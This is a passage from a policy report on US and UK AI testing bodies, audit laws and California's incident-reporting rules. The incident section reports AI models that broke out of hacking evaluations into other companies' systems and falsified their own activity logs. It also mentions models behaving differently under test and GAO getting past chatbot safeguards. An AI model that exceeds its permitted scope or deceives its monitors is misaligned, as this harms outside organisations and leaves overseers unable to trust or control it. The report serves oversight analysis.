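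The order doesn't mention CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are covered, and NIST only advises on the system's design. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so a classified benchmark fits the NSA better. Still, Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

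The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss important models if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

Developers have reasons to volunteer for government testing. The government has intelligence and weapons expertise that companies lack, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For example, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that private evaluators usually can't use classified data.

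Companies may also volunteer for tests out of fear. The government showed in June that it could cut off access to a model without a licensing law, and a developer might reasonably worry that refusing a test would make this more likely. Officials could get more access as a result, but companies also have a reason to share as little as possible, since the government might use a bad result against them.

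Nobody outside the process can properly assess the terms of the White House's voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August but hadn't released the document, the measures it would use or a start date. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

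The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The delay could be a serious problem unless the government also extended the 30-day limit.

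### Why UK AISI seems to have more influence

UK AISI can't order developers to do anything either, but it has better connections inside government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. If its testers find that a model can break into networks, they can warn network defenders even if the developer does nothing.

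Developers also cooperate with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which advertises "priority access to top models" and has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

If Transformer read the reports correctly, UK AISI had enough access to find real weaknesses, and the companies thought its findings were worth publishing. The comparison is weaker evidence about CAISI, because it covers only two reports and the companies chose what to include. CAISI may have found nothing or run different tests. Confidentiality terms or classification may also have kept its findings out.

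Credits in company reports are also a poor measure of influence, because a company can thank a tester for finding a flaw and still release the model without fixing it. Better evidence would be a company delaying a release because of a test, or a minister changing a decision. Transformer's evidence that UK AISI has more influence within government is mostly about who holds which job and which agencies work together. This makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't show how often the institute changes anyone's mind.

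UK AISI is not independent of politicians. Ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025. Its access to the prime minister's office depends partly on who holds a few jobs, so a new government could end that access quickly.

### Two views of White House control

UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister seems to be one of its strengths, which makes CAISI's new reporting line harder to judge. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's staff closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because advice is only useful if it reaches the people making decisions, and the White House made the important decisions about Mythos and Fable with little involvement from CAISI.

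Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. It could also exaggerate the danger of a model from a company it dislikes. The administration's hostility to Anthropic makes this a real concern. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

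The Associated Press reports a concern that findings could be altered, but does not report that any have been. While CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if they were. The usual way to get the benefits of political access without most of the risk is to let an agency brief leaders privately and also publish its results. CAISI lost the publishing part of that arrangement in June. Because the new reporting line is informal, Congress may also find it hard to learn who asked for a change or when.

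### What a law could protect

The most popular remedy is to write CAISI into law. H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would do so. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also has a section on the centre. Transformer argues that a law would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to get rid of and might help it attract staff.

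The June text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have prevented little of what happened in 2026.

| What happened in 2026 | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | No. The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| CAISI stopped publishing model reports | Probably not. The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to |
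| Officials largely left CAISI out of the Mythos and Fable decisions | Partly. The White House must include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, but nobody has to follow the director's advice |
| CAISI's name changed | Probably. The name would be in a statute, which Trump's September order doesn't override |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | No. The director may also send advice directly to the National Security Council |

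The seat in White House discussions is the bill's most useful protection. It would make it unlawful to leave the experts out of a formal process, though it wouldn't help if the president settled a question over the phone with a few advisers. The committee amended the bill before approving it, but these provisions probably survived. According to the House Science Committee, the sponsor's substitute text made only conforming and technical changes.

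The bill also has drawbacks. Information that a developer gives CAISI couldn't become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Developers would probably share more under these terms. But if CAISI learned from a company's files that the company's safeguards didn't work, California couldn't use that information to act against it. The law would also expire after five years, so CAISI might have to fight for its existence again under the next administration.

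Another proposal is to move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that H.R. 9363 came from, would have done this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft also had CAISI certify the private bodies that would audit developers. That would be an awkward job for NIST, whose employees had told the Center for AI Policy that they didn't want to enforce AI rules.

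Some legislators have considered a different department because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War knows about military uses, and the State Department knows about diplomacy. But the Department of War is a poor choice for an independent tester, since it buys AI systems and has been in a dispute with Anthropic. Any move would also take up months of a small staff's time, and a security department would probably publish less. H.R. 9363 permits the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department but doesn't require it.

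Congress could make CAISI publish its evaluations, but the case of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office suggests that such a requirement can fail. The law requires the office to post its annual reports to Congress online. By August 2026, it had removed all its public reports from its website and limited access to people with a Defense Department access card, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

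Legislators noticed and demanded an explanation, which is one advantage of a legal duty. A duty for CAISI would be harder to evade if it set a deadline and required a written reason for anything left out. It would need exceptions, because a report shouldn't teach readers how to defeat a model's safeguards. CSET accepts that the government may want to keep some capabilities secret temporarily, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. Developers might also refuse voluntary tests if the results had to be published, so compulsory publication works best alongside compulsory access.

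A fixed term for the director would help only if the law also limited dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Congress may not be able to offer much protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress couldn't shield the single head of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal by the president. The ruling left Congress more room to protect junior officials with limited duties, who might include a director who only tests models and gives advice. Protection would also make an incompetent director harder to remove.

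None of these proposals had become law by early December. Saxena reported in September that Representative Obernolte hoped to combine the House's AI bills for a floor vote in December. The new Democratic majorities can investigate without passing legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many promises of oversight, including Senator Ed Markey's suggestion that Congress will issue a large number of subpoenas. A subpoena could force officials to explain why the reports stopped, but it couldn't prevent the next administration from doing the same thing.

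### The Super Intelligence Force

For now, the White House's main body for AI policy is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

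Trump tasked the force with coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Its work also includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks. It has 120 days to make recommendations, until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The administration can extend or transfer the work. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, so any power to act on its recommendations must come from existing agencies or Congress.

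Kupor has suggested the task force wants more than promises from companies. In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government wouldn't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He described a system in which outside auditors report to company boards, and officials can check compliance and take enforcement action. Checking compliance would require people who can test models, and CAISI already has some. Kupor also opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would continue to develop AI.

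The force's most concrete achievement so far is a timetable for the September accord, agreed with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop its models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and a committee of each company's board should have met by then to review compliance.

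At the same meeting, the force and the companies came closest to a finding when they repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The dates for the accord are more useful, because outsiders can check whether companies meet them. But the standards are due only a day before the force's apparent deadline, so the force will have almost no time to find out whether they work before it makes its recommendations.

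## Independent auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers can rely on independent auditors, which are private firms or nonprofits that examine a developer and report what they find. Auditors can pay staff far more than a ministry can and hire foreigners more easily, and the developer usually pays for the audit. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislators are considering how to require audits without expanding government.

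Distrust of the companies is another reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new audit laws, said the state can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that even OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits. Such broad support is possible partly because "audit" can mean very different things.

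### What an auditor does

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check its work on biological weapons risks. They first agree on the scope, meaning which models, risks and dates the audit covers. If the scope includes only the public chatbot, the auditor won't look at a stronger model that the developer uses internally.

The auditor then needs access to a version of the model without safeguards to find out what information the model can provide, because tests of the public chatbot reveal only what gets past the safeguards. Internal logs and interviews can show whether staff ran the tests they described.

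An auditor should gather some evidence itself instead of relying on the company's documents. If the company ran 40 tests and reported four of them wrongly, an auditor who reruns five at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four. Rerunning ten raises the chance to 70%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company that knew which tests to expect could make sure it reported those accurately.

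Auditors then need a standard to judge against. AI auditors have nothing as settled as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Finally, the auditor reports its findings, including anything it couldn't check, and someone has to respond. The company might fix a problem, dispute it or take no action on the report.

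### Following a framework and being safe

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework or whether its model is safe. For example, a framework might promise to test every new model with 200 multiple-choice biology questions and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80%. If the latest model scored 74%, the company would release it without those safeguards.

A compliance auditor would pass the company after confirming that the test took place before release and that the score was correct. A safety auditor would ask whether multiple-choice questions can show how much the model helps a novice, and might run a longer test that finds serious danger. The company could therefore truthfully advertise a clean compliance audit of a dangerous model, or fail a compliance audit of a harmless one because it skipped the test.

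Compliance audits are still useful, since a company that breaks its written commitments probably can't be trusted to keep informal ones. But an audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks compliance with, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks commit companies to little.

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report came closer to a safety audit. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against people. METR saw more of the report than the public did and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but disputed parts of the reasoning. The review assessed only Anthropic's argument about sabotage risk, so it was much narrower than an audit of the whole company.

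### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state. SB 813 lets the state recognise some of them as independent verification organisations, which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

Nine days later, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadlines forward.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
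|---|---|---|
| What it sets up | A public register of AI auditors | State recognition of expert verification organisations |
| Is it compulsory for auditors? | Yes, from January 2029 | No |
| Original deadline for the state | 1 January 2029, to open the register | 1 January 2028, to publish criteria |
| Deadline under the order | 1 December 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| Possible penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of recognition |

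The order speeds up the state's work but doesn't change the date on which AB 1405 makes unregistered auditing illegal. The register could therefore be open for 13 months before auditors have to join it.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so registration would cover audits of whether they do. It may not cover tests of whether a model is dangerous, because no California law sets a general safety standard for models.

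AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work or taking on an audit in which they have a financial or personal interest that would impair their judgement. They can't assign anyone who had a significant role at the company in the matter being audited during the previous year. Individual auditors can't look for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version also banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban, so an auditor could join the company right after the audit if nobody had discussed the job beforehand. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of most of these.

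The auditor's report has to describe:

- the scope, the results and the evidence for them
- possible remedies for each weakness, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as the audit covers them
- what the auditor couldn't assess, including gaps in its access.

The requirement to disclose gaps is especially useful because a reader could otherwise assume there were no problems when the auditor lacked the access to find them. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor keeps its records for ten years, and officials can seek information if they investigate a complaint.

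SB 813 requires a recognised verification organisation to report to the state and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The reports don't have to include what the organisation found at any developer, so officials could receive every report and still not know whether any model had failed.

### No duty to be audited

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 expressly rules out that interpretation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, according to LegiPlex. SB 53 originally required audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that legislators dropped them to satisfy opponents. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

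California's SB 813 instead offers companies possible help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version offered much more help, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

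Under the final law, a hospital suing over a cyberattack wouldn't have to overcome that presumption. The developer could still show the court a clean audit, and lawyers writing for Mondaq think judges may treat one as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the hospital if it described the weakness that caused the attack and the developer had ignored the finding. Companies therefore have a reason to be audited if they are careful, but to avoid an audit if they expect it to find problems.

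The November proposals would change this by making independent testing compulsory. According to UA.News, verification organisations would need a state licence and enough access to the models, and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The proposals would fix the largest gaps in the September laws. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that legislators can take them up when they return on 7 December.

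### The federal version

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in early December, would require both kinds of check. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, according to BillTrack50. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. This second duty would therefore apply to only a few companies. The judgement would also cover models used inside the company, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X.

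The Commerce Department would license and supervise the verifiers and could revoke their licences. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists misrepresentation and loss of independence among the grounds for revocation.

A verifier's advice does not appear to bind the developer, which would explain why Fathom wants the government to have stronger powers to act early. As introduced, the bill allows its emergency restrictions only when danger is imminent. If a verifier reported that a developer's safeguards were too weak, officials might have no clear power to order a fix until the danger became imminent.

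One argument for keeping auditors' advice non-binding is that a private organisation able to stop a release would hold a public power without answering to voters, and its mistakes could cost a developer billions. The usual solution is to let the auditor find the facts and a public official decide what to do about them. For that to work, the official needs to have the findings, and the authority to act, well before an emergency.

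Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone aren't enough. His plan would avoid the problems of a private audit market, but it would need many more government testers.

### Who pays

SB 813 lets a verification organisation take money from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The company can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. Because there are only a few very large developers, losing one client could cost an auditor a big share of its income. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported.

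Fathom expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods. This might happen if clients want the most reliable audit, but clients that want a clean report will choose the most lenient firm, and competition will then make audits worse.

One remedy is for the state to assign auditors, which California's expert panel has asked it to consider. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

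For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading over the legal limit as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, which two honest testing teams may assess differently. Still, the result is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

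A central fund for AI audits could work the same way, with developers paying a fee to the state and the state hiring the auditor. California's panel has proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but that money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so the surcharge wouldn't change who pays the auditor.

### Access and the supply of auditors

Companies control most of the data and computing power that a serious audit needs. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that this limits outside audits, and that most people able to evaluate frontier models already work for the laboratories building them.

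Newsom's September order asked officials to study placing verification organisations inside the laboratories. Auditors on site could read internal logs and watch how staff handle a failed test. Logs of ordinary use would also help them detect models that behave differently when they recognise a test. But auditors who share an office with a company's engineers for a year may start to see problems as the engineers do, so the organisations would need to rotate their staff.

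The shortage of people is harder to fix. If six developers each needed 20 auditors all year, the work would take 120 people, or four organisations the size of METR. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are trying to hire from the same small pool. Higher salaries at private audit firms might attract some engineers from the developers, but they could also draw testers out of government. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if only three firms are qualified and two have recently worked for the developer.

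A shortage of auditors could also turn a safety rule into a barrier. The amuse on X newsletter describes a hypothetical city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act would limit this risk by requiring verifiers only for the largest developers. It would also have GAO, the congressional auditor, review the verifier market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to new firms.

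Registration could add to the cost. State officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full amount, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could use tax money to lower fees and keep small auditors in the market.

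### When the overseer is weak

Even good auditors need oversight, and American aviation is a cautionary example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to carry out some safety checks on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised about 1,500 people doing this work at Boeing.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. The company later made the software much more powerful, but important FAA officials didn't know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

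The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed to oversee the company properly. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

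Unlike Boeing's checkers, AI auditors would at least work for a separate organisation. But the FAA had decades of experience, its own engineers and the power to ground planes. California's Government Operations Agency, which will recognise verification organisations, has none of these advantages with frontier models. CAISI has more expertise but very little money. New York City's hiring law has shown that compulsory audits can achieve little when the department in charge doesn't enforce them.

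Flying became very safe while the FAA was relying on delegation, so the aviation case doesn't show that delegation always fails. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each person who does the checks and banned managers from interfering with them.

For AI, the government could test a random sample of audited models itself. If officials quickly found a serious danger that the auditor had missed, they would have reason to examine the auditor's other work. GAO has shown that a small team can run similar tests. In covert tests in spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the companies, and ranking auditors would require many more trials.

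Penalties for false reports work best when combined with such tests. Suppose a false clean report lets an auditor keep a contract worth $5 million, and the government has a 10% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable, which would bankrupt most auditors. If the government caught half of all false reports, a fine just above $10 million would be enough. The penalty should apply only to auditors who lie or report tests they never ran, because punishing honest mistakes would encourage auditors to fill their reports with caveats and avoid firm conclusions.

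AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after it has had a chance to correct or contest the violation. The state can also refer the auditor to the Attorney General. Losing the right to work is a serious threat to a firm with many clients, but the state would first have to discover that a report was false.

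## Incident reports, investigations and enforcement

An auditor may visit a developer once a year. If a model does something dangerous between visits, officials depend on the developer to tell them and need the power to act on what they hear. Two disclosures in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic each said their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during evaluations of hacking ability.

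### What California requires

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four situations:

- somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
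- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, turns into actual harm
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the clause on deception can apply before harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the Act unless it led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

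A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. Both deadlines start at discovery, so neither requires a developer to look for incidents.

The report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency after considering trade secrets and security. The Act doesn't let the office inspect the developer or order it to fix anything, though Newsom's November proposals would let officials order an emergency shutdown.

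Only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. Large frontier developers have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the Act for ignoring it.

Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office doesn't have to review them. The public can't read what developers submit, because the Act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. CalMatters (2025) lists this among the law's shortcomings, though a detailed public report could help attackers, and companies may be more candid in private. The legislature and governor will get an anonymised summary each year, with the first due by 1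 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying any of them.

### Whistleblowers

Since Cal OES can't inspect a developer, it may hear of a concealed incident only if an employee comes forward. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and update them monthly on the company's response.

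The whistleblower protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a week after the researcher writes to the Attorney General, the researcher has to show that the letter probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if the researcher wins, can make the company pay the researcher's legal fees.

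But the Act covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming in the logs may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of the law, though it is less help to someone worried about a dangerous but legal test.

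SB 53's whistleblower protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It doesn't name journalists or even Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports, so an employee who took a concern to Cal OES might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### The July incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face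 had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three versions of its Claude model had accessed the systems of three organisations, according to Euronews (2026). Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April and says it stopped all cyber tests on the day the search began. Outlook Business reports that two of the organisations were unaware of the incidents until Anthropic contacted them. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which is a good reason for developers to share reports with one another.

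| Rule | Did it require a report? | What officials heard |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES | No SB 53 report is publicly known |
| EU AI Act | Lawyers disagree | Both companies briefed the European Commission before going public |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it starts in January 2027 | Nothing under the Act |
| US federal law | No general duty to report AI incidents | OpenAI says it told law enforcement and other authorities |

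The EU briefings come from officials whom The Financial Express quoted on 31 July, and OpenAI's contact with law enforcement from a company spokesperson.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, because nobody had died or been injured. KQED gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

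That difference may matter because an outside review by METR and Redwood Research found in late August that the models had falsified parts of their own activity records. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to escape monitoring. To win a case, the Attorney General would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. But Cal OES gave its view in August before the review came out, so that view may not be final.

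OpenAI let the investigators examine only an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A public investigator with legal powers could ask what the company knew and when. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

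Meta also disclosed that its models had broken out of tests, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A Cal OES spokesperson replied that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the text fairly, but a state that wants early warning of loss of control would presumably want reports of models breaking into another company.

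OpenAI says the UK government's AISI warned it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. The warning came out of a working relationship between AISI and the company, and British law didn't require it. OpenAI has since promised clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents.

### Why incident rules miss things

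The weakness in SB 53 that became clear in July was already visible in the spring. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined reporting rules as they stood in April. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no action. They also showed where existing rules, including SB 53 and the AI Act, were likely to miss serious incidents.

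If incidents are reported only after harm is confirmed, it may be too late to prevent an attack. A developer may see its model give someone real help with a weapon and never find out what that person did next. The police might find the weapon without knowing that a model was involved. In public health, by contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues would treat a developer's loss of control over its model the same way, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have triggered immediate escalation under their criteria.

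Their account slightly overstates what must be reported under SB 53. They say that stolen weights count if the theft leads to property damage, but that definition comes from the Act's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty's clause on stolen weights does not include property damage.

Rules that judge each incident separately can also miss a pattern. In one of the ten cases, people used xAI's Grok to produce sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The harm from millions of such images is severe, even if each one might look moderate when judged alone. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a cause. Grouping would also have changed how the July incidents looked. Each company could plausibly treat its own breakout as an isolated mistake, but breakouts at three companies suggest that test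 environments across the industry couldn't contain the newest models.

Some legal tests are also impractical. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to list all those obligations, decide what counts as breaching each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its data. That is too much to do from scratch within a 15-day deadline. The rules for financial firms use thresholds that staff can check, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a failure lasting more than 24 hours. California's thresholds are just as clear but much higher, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below all of them.

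Other harms never become a single reportable event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal rate and raising the alarm when losses go well above it. This would require companies to measure the same things in the same way, which they don't yet do.

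Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Broader reporting would also cost money. If new rules produced 1,000 reports a year and each took two days to review, Cal OES would need about nine full-time reviewers for these reports alone. Requiring only a short form for near misses, and a full report for harm, would reduce the work. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, so that people have less reason to hide them.

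The study's best argument for compulsory reporting is that the developer can usually see a model misbehaving but has little incentive to say so, while the people who could judge the damage can't see the cause. Hugging Face found the intruder in its systems before anyone knew it came from an OpenAI test, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's case noticed nothing.

### Capability tests and emergency planning

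A capability evaluation can give officials more time than even a prompt incident report, which arrives after something has gone wrong. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were ready. Crossing a threshold isn't a critical safety incident, so SB 53's 15-day rule didn't apply.

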